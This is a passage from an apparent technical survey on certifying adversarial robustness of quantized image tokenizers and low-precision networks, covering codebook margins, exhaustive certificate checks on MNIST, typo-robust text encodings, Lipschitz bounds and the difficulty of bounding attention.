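| No rounding | 95.0% | 4.2% | 87.3% | 45.5% |

For the ordinary network, each gain in clean accuracy came with some loss of resistance to attack. Rounding barely helped the adversarially trained network, and hurt it considerably when the codebook was very small. Chen and colleagues suggest that a changed codeword affects such a network less because images lie further from the point where its output would change.

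The conflict is more severe for some data than for others. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which almost every pixel is nearly black or nearly white, rounding to two codewords left clean accuracy at 99.2% and raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 80.9%, when the attack could change each pixel by up to 30% of the brightness range. The wide gap between the codewords didn't hurt clean accuracy because hardly any pixels fell in it.

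Encoder features have far more dimensions than colours, so codewords have more room to spread out. If each of 16,000 cells contains a ball of radius *m*, and all the balls fit inside a larger ball of radius *R*, then comparing volumes shows that *R*/*m* must be at least 16,000^(1/*n*) in *n* dimensions. That is about 126 in two dimensions but only 1.16 in 64. This bound therefore rules out large margins in two dimensions but almost nothing in 64. In 64 dimensions, the positions of real images' features limit the margins.

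With a continuous encoder, no codebook can give every possible image a positive margin unless it gives them all the same tokens. If a photograph of a dog fades gradually into one of a cat, the encoder moves each feature vector along an unbroken path. Any token that differs between the two photographs therefore has to change somewhere along the way, and at that point the margin is zero. A defender can only hope that the images people actually send lie away from the cell boundaries.

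Statisticians have stated that hope precisely. Levrard (2013), in *Margin Conditions for Vector Quantization*, limits the share of data within a distance *t* of any boundary of the best possible codebook to

*B* *p*_min *t* / (128*M*²), for all *t* up to some radius.

Here *B* is the smallest distance between two codewords, *p*_min is the share of data in the least-used cell, and *M* is the radius of a ball, centred at the origin, that contains all the data. Levrard uses the condition to show that a codebook learned from samples approaches the best one quickly, a result that doesn't involve attackers. The condition is also very strict. With 16,000 codewords, *p*_min is at most 1/16,000 and *B* at most 2*M*, so no more than about one feature in 100 million could lie within 0.01*M* of a boundary. The condition is an assumption about the data, and choosing the nearest codeword doesn't ensure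 that it holds.

A defender wants a clean image and its attacked copy to round to the same tokens. People who study what a model's internal states preserve consider such a merger a failure. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) derives how fine a rounding grid must be so that no two prompts in a given set end up with the same rounded state. A quantizer merges everything that falls in the same cell, whether the difference came from an attacker or from a detail that matters.

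### Learned codebooks and fixed grids

Some tokenizers don't learn their codewords. *Finite Scalar Quantization* (Mentzer, Minnen and colleagues, 2023) introduced one such method to image tokenizers. The encoder reduces each feature to a few numbers, limits each number to a fixed range with a tanh function, and rounds it to the nearest integer. Five numbers with 8, 8, 8, 6 and 5 possible values give 15,360 codewords, close to Q-MLLM's 16,000.

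The cells are cubes with sides of length 1, which makes the margin easy to compute. If *z* is the vector after squeezing, the margin is

½ − max_i |*z*_i − round(*z*_i)|.

The rounding error in each number can never exceed half a grid step. This holds even in the outermost cells, because the tanh function keeps values from passing the last integer. The other two bounds are also known before training. In the five-number design, ρ is √5/2, or about 1.12, and the diameter is √188, or about 13.7.

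This margin applies after the squeezing step. For a number rounded to one of eight levels, that step can magnify a change up to about 3.5 times, so the guarantee for the encoder's raw output is correspondingly smaller.

A grid rules out the very thin cells that can form where a learned codebook's codewords crowd together, but it doesn't push features towards the centres of its cells. Mentzer and colleagues train without a loss that would do this, and they want the encoder to spread information over as many cells as possible. If the five numbers were independent and spread evenly within their cells, the average margin would be 0.5/6, or about 0.08 of a step.

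A learned codebook has no such limit, because it can place its codewords wherever the data cluster and leave wide gaps between them. In practice, some of its codewords may go unused. Mentzer and colleagues found that image tokenizers with learned codebooks of more than 2,048 entries used fewer than half of them, while the grid used nearly all of its combinations even at about 16,000. The two methods produced images of about the same quality at the codebook size used for the main comparison.

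Codewords that ordinary images never use can still reduce margins, because an attacker can push features across their boundaries. A feature's margin is a minimum over competing codewords, so deleting a codeword never lowers the margin of features that round to a different one. A developer could therefore delete the unused codewords without losing information about ordinary images, though margins might grow only slightly.

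The survey *Discrete Tokenization for Multimodal LLMs* (2025) describes other fixed designs, including some whose codewords are binary strings. If each bit encodes the sign of one coordinate, the margin is the smallest absolute value among the coordinates, which is at most 1/8 for a feature vector of length 1 with 64 coordinates.

### Why training doesn't ensure a margin

Learned codebooks do come with a training loss that pulls features towards codewords. van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017) introduced it in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, the paper behind most discrete image tokenizers. Their "commitment loss" is

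β‖*h* − *a*‖²,

where *a* is the nearest codeword, which the loss treats as fixed, and β is a weight that they set to 0.25. A second term moves the codewords towards the features. The purpose was to stop the encoder's output from growing without limit, and robustness played no part in it.

The loss can still help by reducing *r*, the distance from *h* to *a*. Let *s* be the distance from *a* to the nearest other codeword. The cell's boundary is at least *s*/2 from *a*, so it is at least *s*/2 − *r* from *h*. In the two-dimensional example, this lower bound is 1 − 0.632, or about 0.37. Reducing *r* raises the bound if *s* stays the same.

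The loss doesn't keep *s* fixed, because it involves only the nearest codeword and doesn't push the others away. Shrinking all the features and codewords to a tenth of their size would cut the loss by a factor of 100 and every margin by a factor of ten, without changing any tokens. One can therefore infer little about margins from a low loss without comparing it with the spacing of the codewords.

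The loss is also an average over training images, so a small loss doesn't guarantee that every feature has a margin. Suppose the codewords are 2 apart, 99 features out of 100 lie exactly on a codeword, and the last lies on a boundary. The average squared distance is only 0.01, but the last feature has no margin, and an attacker needs only one such feature. The encoder may put the features of new images anywhere, and an attacker will search for images whose features land on the wrong side of a boundary.

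Speech tokenizers, which turn audio into tokens by similar methods, show that ordinary training can do little to keep tokens stable. *StableToken* (2025) reports that these tokenizers often produce unstable sequences under slight noise, and attributes this partly to a training signal that never requires the features to stay the same when noise is added. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) describes an attack on one such tokenizer that changed 99.7% of its tokens on average.

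Training on attacked inputs works better. After Bhagwatkar and colleagues fine-tuned their encoders this way, the tokens became stable against the attacks they tried. Their loss measures how far a feature moves but doesn't account for its margin, which is how far it can move in any direction without changing its token. A feature that shifts by 0.1 keeps its token if its margin is 0.2 but may lose it if its margin is 0.05.

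## Where has a discretization certificate been computed?

Most discretization certificates computed so far cover models that round the raw input. The attacker's budget directly limits how far each input value can move before rounding, so there is no need to calculate how much an encoder magnifies the change. Chen and colleagues computed such certificates in 2018 for classifiers that round each pixel to a colour in a small codebook.

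### Checking every image an attacker can reach

Suppose an attacker may change each value in an image by at most ε. For each pixel *x*ᵢ, Chen and colleagues list the codewords that the altered pixel might round to. If *a* is the nearest codeword, the list contains every codeword *c* with

‖*x*ᵢ − *c*‖ < ‖*x*ᵢ − *a*‖ + 2ε.

A codeword outside a pixel's list can't become that pixel's nearest codeword, by the same reasoning as for the half-gap bound. The procedure then runs the classifier on every image that can be formed by taking one codeword from each pixel's list. If the classifier gives the right label every time, no attack within the budget can succeed on the original image.

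This check can succeed where the margin alone gives no guarantee, because the certificate holds even if a pixel near a boundary changes its codeword, as long as the classifier's output stays the same.

For a black-and-white image with codewords 0 and 1, the boundary lies at 0.5. With a budget of 0.1, only pixels between 0.4 and 0.6 can switch codewords. An image with three such pixels has 2³ = 8 reachable versions after rounding, which a computer can check immediately. With a budget of 0.3, every pixel between 0.2 and 0.8 can switch, and each one doubles the number of versions.

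In this example an attacker can reach every combination, because an ℓ∞ budget applies to each pixel separately. With colours, the list may include codewords that no permitted change can reach. The check is then stricter than necessary, but passing it still proves robustness.

### Results on handwritten digits

Chen and colleagues ran the check on the 10,000 MNIST test images, using two codewords and an adversarially trained classifier. They gave up on an image if it had more combinations than a cap, which was between 2²⁵ (about 34 million) and 2³⁰ (about a billion) depending on the budget.

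| ℓ∞ budget | Certified | Wrong on at least one combination | Too many to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.1% | 1.9% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 97.43% | 2.14% | 0.43% |
| 0.10 | 96.43% | 2.27% | 1.3% |
| 0.15 | 69.01% | 1.81% | 29.18% |
| 0.20 | 24.96% | 0.66% | 74.38% |
| 0.25 | 10.37% | 0.15% | 89.48% |
| 0.30 | 4.31% | 0.02% | 95.67% |

The best earlier result they cite for a budget of 0.1 is 94.18%, from a considerably more complicated method. Their own result was soon surpassed. Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Defending against Whitebox Adversarial Attacks via Randomized Discretization*, cite a certified accuracy of 97.7% for interval bound propagation, which carries upper and lower limits on every value through the layers of a network.

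At a budget of 0.3, the certified accuracy is 4.31%, far below the 97.24% that Chen and colleagues measured under attack. Almost all of this gap comes from the 95.67% of images on which the check couldn't finish, and very few combinations fooled the classifier. Almost all the images it did finish passed, but they had the fewest changeable pixels, so their success is little evidence about the rest.

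In the median MNIST image, about 47 of the 784 pixels could switch, presumably at the 0.3 budget. Those pixels give 2⁴⁷, or about 140 trillion, combinations, roughly four million times the cap. The paper gives 47 as the number of combinations, but by its own formula 47 is the number of pixels that could switch.

### Why photographs are harder

The photographs in CIFAR-10 lack MNIST's wide gap between black and white. They contain about four million distinct colours, and Chen and colleagues saw no separate clusters when they plotted samples of these colours. The colours are densest along the line of greys, so the researchers' algorithm picked codewords there. These codewords represent strong colours badly and also lack wide gaps between them.

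With 300 codewords, the median CIFAR-10 image has about 300²⁷⁶ reachable combinations, a number with 684 digits. The count would be the same if each of the 1,024 pixels could reach between four and five codewords.

There are too many combinations to check one by one, but that doesn't show that any of them would fool the classifier. A classifier that ignored its input would give the same answer on all of them. Chen and colleagues argue that ordinary networks' answers change erratically close to most images, so some reachable combination is very likely to get the wrong label. Their attacks on ordinary networks support this argument. For adversarially trained networks, which held up better, the count mostly shows that proving robustness by checking every combination is infeasible on photographs.

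### What separate clusters would guarantee

Chen and colleagues also prove a theorem about idealized images whose colours do form clusters. Each pixel starts as one of several true colours, all at least Γ apart, and random noise then moves it by at most Γ/8. Their algorithm builds the codebook by picking the most common colour in the training images, removing all colours close to it, and repeating. With enough training data, each codeword very probably lies within a small distance ν of a true colour.

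Under the theorem, if Γ is greater than 16ν, rounding turns any attack with a budget of up to 5ν into an error of at most ν per pixel. A classifier that tolerates errors of this size is then safe against attacks up to five times as large.

The numbers come from adding up distances. An attacked pixel is at most Γ/8 + 5ν from its true colour, and therefore at most Γ/8 + 6ν from the codeword for that colour. It is at least 7Γ/8 − 6ν from every other codeword. The pixel keeps its codeword if

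7Γ/8 − 6ν > Γ/8 + 6ν,

which simplifies to Γ > 16ν. Repeating the sum for a general budget ε gives ε < 3Γ/8 − ν, so the factor of five isn't fixed, and colours that are further apart allow larger attacks.

The theorem is stronger than "5ν becomes ν" suggests. In its idealized setting, a clean image and its attacked copy round to the same codewords, so the attack has no effect. The remaining error of ν comes only from the imperfect codebook.

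Real images don't satisfy the assumptions exactly. Even in MNIST, the grey pixels along the edges of pen strokes are too far from both black and white, so certificates for MNIST require checking combinations as well as measuring margins.

A codebook chosen separately for each image can sometimes give a guarantee where a fixed one can't. *Content-Adaptive Pixel Discretization to Improve Model Robustness* (2020) considers images with only two colours, a distance *w* apart. For any fixed codebook, one of the colours may lie so close to a boundary that a tiny change pushes it across. If the defender picks the codewords after seeing the image, the two groups of pixels stay distinguishable under changes of up to *w*/4. But photographs have far more than two colours, and the codebooks of image tokenizers are fixed after training.

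### Replacing the list with a probability bound

Zhang and Liang also choose codewords from the image itself, but they avoid listing combinations. They add random noise to each pixel, round the result to the nearest of a few colours, and combine the classifier's votes over many noisy copies. Let *m* be the gap between the probability of the right label and that of the most likely wrong one. An attack can reduce this gap by at most √(2*D*), where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the probability distributions of the processed clean and attacked images differ. The right label therefore remains the most likely if *D* < *m*²/2.

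But the bound on *D* adds up contributions from all the pixels. For noise without rounding, it is *n*ε²/(2σ²), where *n* is the number of colour values and σ is the strength of the noise. A 299×299 colour image has 268,203 values, so with σ = 32 on the scale from 0 to 255, the bound is about 131ε². Since *m* can't exceed 1, the certificate needs this to be below ½, so ε has to be below about 0.06.

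Rounding reduced the bound to about a third of its value, which raises the largest possible ε to about 0.11. This agrees with Zhang and Liang's results on ImageNet photographs, where they could certify robustness only for budgets below 0.1, a tenth of a colour step. Yet their rounded images kept 56.0% accuracy under an attack with a budget of 1, and 29.4% with a budget of 4. This was a serious test because the attack averaged gradients over 100 noisy copies and used a smooth approximation of the rounding.

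### Aircraft with five measurements

Checking every possibility works very well when the input is small. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, applied it to neural networks that advise pilots or autopilots how to avoid a collision. Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. They put a rounding step in front of the network, which left

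32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672

possible inputs. Running the larger of their two networks on all of these took 0.87 seconds.

One safety property requires the network to advise a strong left turn when an intruder is nearby in a certain position, even if its previous advice was a weak right turn. Only 60 rounded inputs meet this property's conditions, and checking them took 0.002 seconds. A verification program that analysed the network's internal calculations took 171 seconds.

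This guarantee is more useful than a certified radius around one image because it covers every situation that meets the stated conditions, including those nobody has recorded, and concerns whether the advice is right as well as whether it is stable. It also avoids the problem of computer arithmetic, because Jia and Rinard can run the check on the same software that will run on the aircraft. Discretization loses some precision in the input, which is acceptable here because developers had already trained such networks to imitate a table with the same grid of values.

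### Typos in text

A sentence has far too many possible misspellings to check individually. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) dealt with this by designing a codebook around the attack. The attacker may make one typo in every word, by inserting, deleting or replacing a letter or by swapping two neighbouring letters, but cannot change the first or last character. Under these rules, "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 variants. Film reviews in one of the paper's datasets average about 10⁹⁷ variants.

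The defence replaces each word with a representative of its group before the language model BERT reads the sentence. Jones and colleagues grouped the 100,000 most frequent English words according to which typos they share. For example, an attacker can turn both "at" and "aunt" into "aut". If the two words are in different groups, "aut" must be assigned to one group, and that typo in the other word will change what BERT reads. Putting both words in the same group prevents this, but BERT can then no longer tell them apart.

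The paper tests two ways of grouping words. One joins all words linked by a chain of shared typos, which makes the encoding very stable but merges many words that have little in common. The other keeps some frequent words separate if this preserves enough information. Misspellings outside the vocabulary go to the group of the most frequent word that could have produced them.

After this step, a sentence and all its variants usually have only a few possible encodings. Jones and colleagues ran BERT on each encoding and counted the sentence as robust only if every answer was right. They counted the 0.009% of examples with more than 10,000 encodings as failures. For 66% of the film reviews, all the variants had the same encoding, so the attacker could not change BERT's answer. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, the share was 25%.

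The table gives average accuracy on six language tasks. For the systems without grouping, the accuracy figures under attack come from a limited search for harmful typos, so their true worst-case accuracy may be lower. The figures for the grouped systems cover every permitted typo.

| System | No typos | With adversarial typos |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2% | at most 6.6% |
| Spelling corrector and BERT | 78.2% | at most 35.3% |
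| Groups joined by any shared typo | 72.7% | 70.0% |
| Groups that keep some words separate | 76.1% | 71.3% |

The guarantee lowers ordinary accuracy by about ten points. The loss is larger on a task that requires comparing the meanings of two sentences, where accuracy fell from 84.6% to 69.1%. The search for harmful typos reduced the better grouped system's accuracy to 73.4%, only about two points above the exact worst case. This gap between the tests and the proof is smaller than the one for MNIST at a budget of 0.3.

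The method requires listing the changes an attacker can make to each word. Jones and colleagues say it would extend easily to replacing words with synonyms, but that inserted sentences and rearranged grammar are harder to handle. Many jailbreaks rely on added text or completely different wording, so a guarantee against typos wouldn't cover them.

### From pixels to learned features

Chen and colleagues say in their introduction that their arguments extend from single pixels to patches. The certificate itself does extend, because a defender can list the codewords within reach of each patch and check the combinations. However, a patch can move further than a pixel. A 14×14 colour patch, the size that LLaVA-1.5 uses, contains 588 values, so changing each by 8/255 can move the patch a Euclidean distance of 0.76. The codewords have to be far enough apart to allow for that movement.

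Dong and Mao (2023), in *Adversarial Defenses via Vector Quantization*, extended the noisy rounding of Zhang and Liang to patches. Under an attack with a budget of 16/255 on CIFAR-10, their version with overlapping 4×4 patches kept 62.0% accuracy, compared with 3.5% for the best pixel version they tested. They also claim higher certified accuracy but report no figure for it. They estimated the divergence *D* only for particular attacked images, using a statistical model whose settings greatly affected the estimate. A certificate would have to bound *D* for every image within the budget.

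The pessimistic conclusion about photographs applies less directly to learned features, because a defender can train an encoder to place its features close to codewords and far from boundaries. Colours in photographs blend into one another regardless of what the defender does. Ordinary training doesn't ensure that features stay far from boundaries, and the tokenizers that Bhagwatkar and colleagues attacked lost most of their accuracy, but a different training method might do better.

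Even with well-clustered features, checking combinations of codewords would be slow for a multimodal model. If ten of Q-MLLM's patches could each switch between two codewords, checking all 1,024 combinations one after another at 1.18 seconds each would take about 20 minutes for one image and one prompt. With 25 such patches, it would take about 15 months. A practical certificate would therefore need nearly every patch to keep its token.

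It would also need a limit on how far the features can move. Defining the budget in feature space can avoid this requirement. Voráček and Hein certified nearest-example classifiers under LPIPS, which measures how different two images look by comparing their features in a fixed neural network. Khan and colleagues report that this classifier had 80.3% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 40.5% certified accuracy. The proof holds for any image within the stated LPIPS distance, but it doesn't establish how much an attacker has to change the pixels to exceed that distance.

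Five arXiv searches in December 2026 found no certificate computed for a learned image codebook. The searches didn't cover work published only elsewhere, so such a certificate may exist. The November 2026 paper *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers* likewise reports that the quantization step "has received almost no attention" in research on attacks against learned representations.

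Two recent papers come close to computing a certificate. The margin argument in *Generalizing GNNs with Tokenized Mixture of Experts* covers every permitted change to a graph, but the experiments delete connections and hide features at random, so they don't establish the largest movement an attacker could cause. Khan and colleagues combine a nearest-example classifier with an image encoder trained to limit such movement. They enforce the limit only at randomly sampled points near the training images, so they describe the robustness as "empirical rather than certified".

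## Can a Lipschitz bound carry the guarantee back to the pixels?

A margin limits how far a feature vector can safely move, but an attacker's budget limits how far the pixels can move. An encoder's Lipschitz constant connects the two. Suppose that near an image *x* the encoder *E* magnifies any change by a factor of at most *L*:

‖*E*(*x* + δ) − *E*(*x*)‖ ≤ *L*‖δ‖.

A token with margin *m* therefore stays the same for every perturbation with

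‖δ‖ < *m*/*L*.

The feature vector in the earlier two-dimensional example had a margin of 0.4. If the encoder magnifies changes at most tenfold, the certified radius is 0.4/10 = 0.04 in the ℓ2 norm. That covers a change of about ten steps out of 255 to one colour value, or an equal change of less than 3% of a step to every value in a 224×224 image.

The Lipschitz bound must hold throughout the region the attacker can reach, not only at *x*. If *L* is proved only for images within distance *r* of *x*, the certified radius is the smaller of *r* and *m*/*L*. A low *L* alone doesn't imply a large radius, because shrinking the features and codewords together reduces *L* and *m* by the same factor and leaves the radius unchanged.

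### Counting the tokens that can change

An image has hundreds of tokens, and the attacker has one budget to spend on all of them. If we join the feature vectors into one long vector that moves by at most *L*ε, then the squared movements of the separate features add up to at most (*L*ε)². Changing token *i* requires a movement of at least its margin *m*ᵢ, so the attacker can change a set *S* of tokens only if

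Σ_{i in S} *m*ᵢ² ≤ (*L*ε)².

If four tokens have margins of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the attacker can cause a total movement of at most 0.35, then at most two tokens can change. The squared margins are 0.01, 0.04, 0.09 and 0.16, and the squared total movement is at most 0.35² = 0.1225. The two smallest squared margins add up to 0.05, which is within this limit, but the three smallest add up to 0.14, which exceeds it.

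Three of the margins are below 0.35, so checking each token separately would have allowed three changes. The joint bound also rules out changing the second and third tokens together, which would require 0.13. Of the 16 possible sets of changed tokens, six remain, including the set with no changes. This leaves fewer combinations for a defender who wants to run the model on every reachable one, as Chen and colleagues did with pixels.

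The smallest margin still determines whether every token stays the same, since the bound has to allow for an attacker who concentrates all the movement on one feature. For large images, the required margin is large. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on a 336×336 image permits an ℓ2 change of 18.3, so with *L* = 1 every token would need a margin above 18.3. If each feature depended only on its own 14×14 patch, only the ℓ2 change within that patch would matter, which is at most 0.76, so a margin just above 0.76 would be enough. But encoders let patches influence one another because what a patch shows often depends on its surroundings.

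### Certification without a codebook

Lipschitz certificates don't need a codebook. An ordinary classifier computes a score for each class and picks the highest. In a tutorial, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give its certified radius in the ℓ2 norm as

(highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 *L*),

where *L* now covers the whole network from pixels to scores. The √2 allows for a perturbation that lowers one score and raises the other at the same time. With scores of 3 and 1 and *L* = 10, the radius is about 0.14. A review, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), extends the result to other norms.

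The certificate for a token has the same form, because a quantizer is a classifier whose classes are codewords. With a codebook, the proof can stop at the quantizer, however sensitive the rest of the model is to its input. Certifying the answer of a continuous multimodal model also requires a Lipschitz constant for the language model and, for each word it chooses, a large enough gap between its top two options.

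Bounding the language model would be very hard. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained text models of 145 million parameters while limiting the size of their weights. A model with a Lipschitz bound below 10 predicted the next token of internet text correctly 21.2% of the time, against 39.4% for an ordinary model. Matching the ordinary model required a bound of 10²⁶⁴, which would shrink any certified radius to practically nothing. The matching model was probably far steadier than its bound implies, since its largest internal value on one batch of text was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. A certificate would still have to use the proven bound.

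For plain image classification, I expect a codebook to make certification harder. All 576 tokens need a margin, even those for patches of sky that don't affect the answer, whereas a classifier without a codebook needs a margin only at its final output, and its intermediate features can change freely.

### Networks built to have a constant of 1

One way to bound *L* is to multiply the layers' constants. A linear layer's constant is the most it can stretch any vector, and common activation functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, have a constant of 1. The product can be far higher than the network's true constant because overestimates multiply over dozens of layers. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every vector unchanged,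 which means their combined constant is 1.

Ordinary training also produces networks that really are sensitive. Brau and colleagues measured the score gap of a standard network, ResNet-56, as they moved away from one CIFAR-10 image. The gap fell from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07, so the network's Lipschitz constant must be at least 100. A network built to have a constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image.

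Such networks rely on orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without stretching them. If no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, neither can the whole network, and the product of the constants is no longer a large overestimate. Developers can add a penalty that pulls the weights towards orthogonality, though this makes them only approximately orthogonal. They can also compute the weights with a formula that always gives a permitted matrix, or restrict each training step so that the weights stay orthogonal. Training must also reward large score gaps, or the certificates will be valid but cover only tiny perturbations.

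The best certified ImageNet results found for 2025 and 2026 come from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026). Its network passes information between neighbouring positions by shifting some of the features one place up, down, left or right. It then multiplies by an orthogonal matrix and takes the absolute value of some of the results. The table gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy at two ℓ2 budgets. Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for each budget.

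| Model | Parameters | Budget 36/255 | Budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6% / 35.0% | 18.8% / 14.2% |
| BRONet, with generated training images | 86 million | 52.3% / 40.7% | not reported |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9% / 40.3% | 40.2% / 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% / 41.2% | 41.0% / 22.4% |

At the smaller budget, the largest LipNeXt beats BRONet by only half a point of certified accuracy with more than 20 times the parameters, although BRONet used extra images. The gain at a budget of 1 is more impressive.

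Both certified budgets are small compared with those used to attack discretized models. If the attacker changes every value in a 224×224 image, an ℓ2 budget of 36/255 allows less than a tenth of a step per colour value. The weaker of the two ℓ∞ budgets that Bhagwatkar and colleagues used, 2/255, allows an ℓ2 change of about 3.0 on an image of that size, which is more than 20 times the smaller certified budget and three times the larger one.

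### What a small constant costs

Ordinary ImageNet classifiers get well over 80% of images right, so even the largest LipNeXt's 57.0% is a heavy loss, and requiring the larger radius lowers accuracy by another 16 points. The loss is much smaller on CIFAR-10, where a LipNeXt with 512 million parameters and generated training images reached 92.7% clean accuracy and 81.7% certified accuracy at 36/255.

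It isn't clear how much of the accuracy loss is unavoidable. Brau and colleagues cite proofs that some networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can approximate any function with that constant, at least when the output is a single number. More data also helps. In one CIFAR-10 study they describe, doubling the training set added about five points of certified accuracy. Some of the sensitivity of ordinary networks may be removable without losing accuracy. By changing the training method, Newhouse and colleagues produced two small networks with the same 45% accuracy on CIFAR-10 but Lipschitz bounds of 15.2 and 7,618.8.

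A multimodal model may also have to read small print, which a large ℓ2 certificate can prevent. Removing a black 2×2-pixel decimal point from a white 336×336 scan changes 12 colour values by their full range, an ℓ2 distance of about 3.5. An ℓ2 certificate needs a radius of 18.3 to cover every ℓ∞ attack of 8/255, and any model with such a certificate at this image must give the same tokens with and without the decimal point. An ℓ∞ certificate of 8/255 would not force this, since no attack within that budget can erase a black dot. Covering faint changes to every pixel therefore requires a method that works with the ℓ∞ norm directly.

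### Why attention is a problem

The encoders in most multimodal models are transformers, which use attention to exchange information between patches. For each patch, an attention layer computes a score against every patch by multiplying their vectors together. It then uses the softmax function to convert the scores into weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the patches' vectors. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2021) proved that this standard form of attention has no global Lipschitz constant in any of the usual norms.

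An example with three one-number "vectors", 0, 10 and −10, shows why. The score of two numbers is their product. The first number has a score of 0 with all three, so it weights them equally and its output is 0. If it changes to 0.001, its scores with 10 and −10 become 0.01 and −0.01, so 10 gets slightly more weight than −10. The output rises to about 0.067, which is 67 times the change in the input. With 100 and −100 in place of 10 and −10, the output changes by about 6,700 times as much as the input. The inputs both set the weights and supply the values being averaged, so larger inputs make attention more sensitive without limit.

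Real images can't make the inputs to attention arbitrarily large, because pixel values have a fixed range and transformers usually rescale each vector first, a step called layer normalization. A finite Lipschitz constant therefore exists for real images, but layer normalization can itself magnify changes greatly when a vector's entries are nearly equal. It divides by their spread, and only a small added term prevents division by zero. *LipShiFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) puts that term at around 10⁻⁶ for a closely related step, which permits a thousandfold magnification.

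Longer inputs weaken the guarantee. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) reports that an attention layer's Lipschitz constant grows with the square root of the number of tokens in the worst case, and roughly with the fourth root on real text. Doubling an image's width and height quadruples the number of patches, which would double the worst-case constant.

Several designs change attention so that it has a Lipschitz constant. Kim and colleagues replaced the product of two vectors with the squared distance between them. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *LipsFormer* that this works only if two normally separate sets of weights are identical, which hurts performance. Their version uses the cosine of the angle between vectors and scales down each block's contribution. They bound the whole network's constant by *e*^κ, where κ is the largest constant of any block. This bound is 7.4 for κ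 = 2 but about 22,000 for κ = 10. Menon and colleagues note that the LipsFormer paper reports no robust accuracy. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) describes newer attention layers, derived from gradient flows, that have a constant of 1.

Menon and colleagues replaced attention with shifts, as Hu and colleagues later did. The table compares the Menon model with CertViT, which uses the squared-distance attention, and with a convolutional network, which combines neighbouring patches using fixed weights. Each cell lists clean accuracy, then certified accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255.

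| Model | Method of mixing patches | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CertViT | Squared-distance attention | 75.1% / 33.1% | 36.3% / 2.3% |
| LipShiFT | Shifts | 73.6% / 65.2% | 36.2% / 28.1% |
| CHORD LiResNet | Convolution | 87.0% / 78.1% | 48.4% / 37.0% |

The convolutional network was trained with generated images for both datasets, but LipShiFT only for CIFAR-10, so the Tiny ImageNet comparison slightly favours the convolutional network. CertViT's clean accuracy is close to LipShiFT's, but its Lipschitz constant is too large. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

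### Bounds for one image at a time

A certificate for one image needs limits that hold under the attack on that image, not a constant that holds everywhere. Interval bound propagation, which surpassed Chen and colleagues' result on MNIST, computes only a lower and upper limit for each value in the network. CROWN, a widely used refinement, uses linear functions of the input as limits. These track how each value depends on the input, so they are usually tighter. CROWN also handles ℓ∞ budgets directly.

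This suits a codebook well because the quantity *g*(*h*) that decides between codewords *a* and *b* is linear in the feature vector, so a program can bound it directly. If the lower bound on *g* is above zero for every rival codeword, the token can't change, and there is no need to compute *L* or the margin. With 576 patches and 15,999 rivals each, there are about 9.2 million conditions to check, although a rough first pass could rule out distant codewords.

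Attention is again the difficulty, and *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) improves one step of the calculation. Given separate limits on each score, it finds the exact worst case of the weighted average by testing only one more candidate than there are tokens. The tests used small networks that tell handwritten 0s from 1s using 16 patches. When the attack could change each pixel by 3% of the brightness range, the share of correctly classified images that could be certified rose from 20.3% with CROWN to 77.8%. With all ten digits and changes of 2%, the share rose from 3.3% to only 12.9%.

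No method that uses only the separate limits can do better than theirs, so further progress has to use the connections between scores. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) does this for single attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. On the heads of GPT-2 small, an early language model, its bounds were typically 4 to 20 times tighter than CROWN's. CROWN's bounds are loose partly because it treats each operation separately and assumes the worst at every step, even if no single input could cause all those worst cases at once. Ataei also proves that finding the exact worst case for a head is NP-hard when the patch being compared with the others can vary too, as it does when an attacker alters the whole image. Computer scientists don't expect any fast method to solve such problems exactly in every case.

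The annual competition for verification programs gives an idea of the scale these methods can handle. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines CROWN with a search that splits hard cases into easier ones. The competition's vision-transformer benchmark uses CIFAR-10 images, which each have 3,072 colour values, compared with 338,688 in the image input to LLaVA-1.5. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that the benchmark's two transformers replace layer normalization with a simpler step.

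### Low-precision networks

"Quantization" also means storing each number in a network as an integer of a few bits, as in the classifiers that Lin and colleagues attacked. In *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks*, Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2022) certify these low-precision networks by carrying lower and upper limits on each value through the integer arithmetic. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so rounding both limits is enough. If a value lies between 0.6 and 1.3, rounding to the nearest integer always gives 1 and the uncertainty disappears. If it lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the result may be 0 or 1 and the uncertainty grows. Their full procedure splits the undecided cases until it either proves robustness or finds a successful attack.

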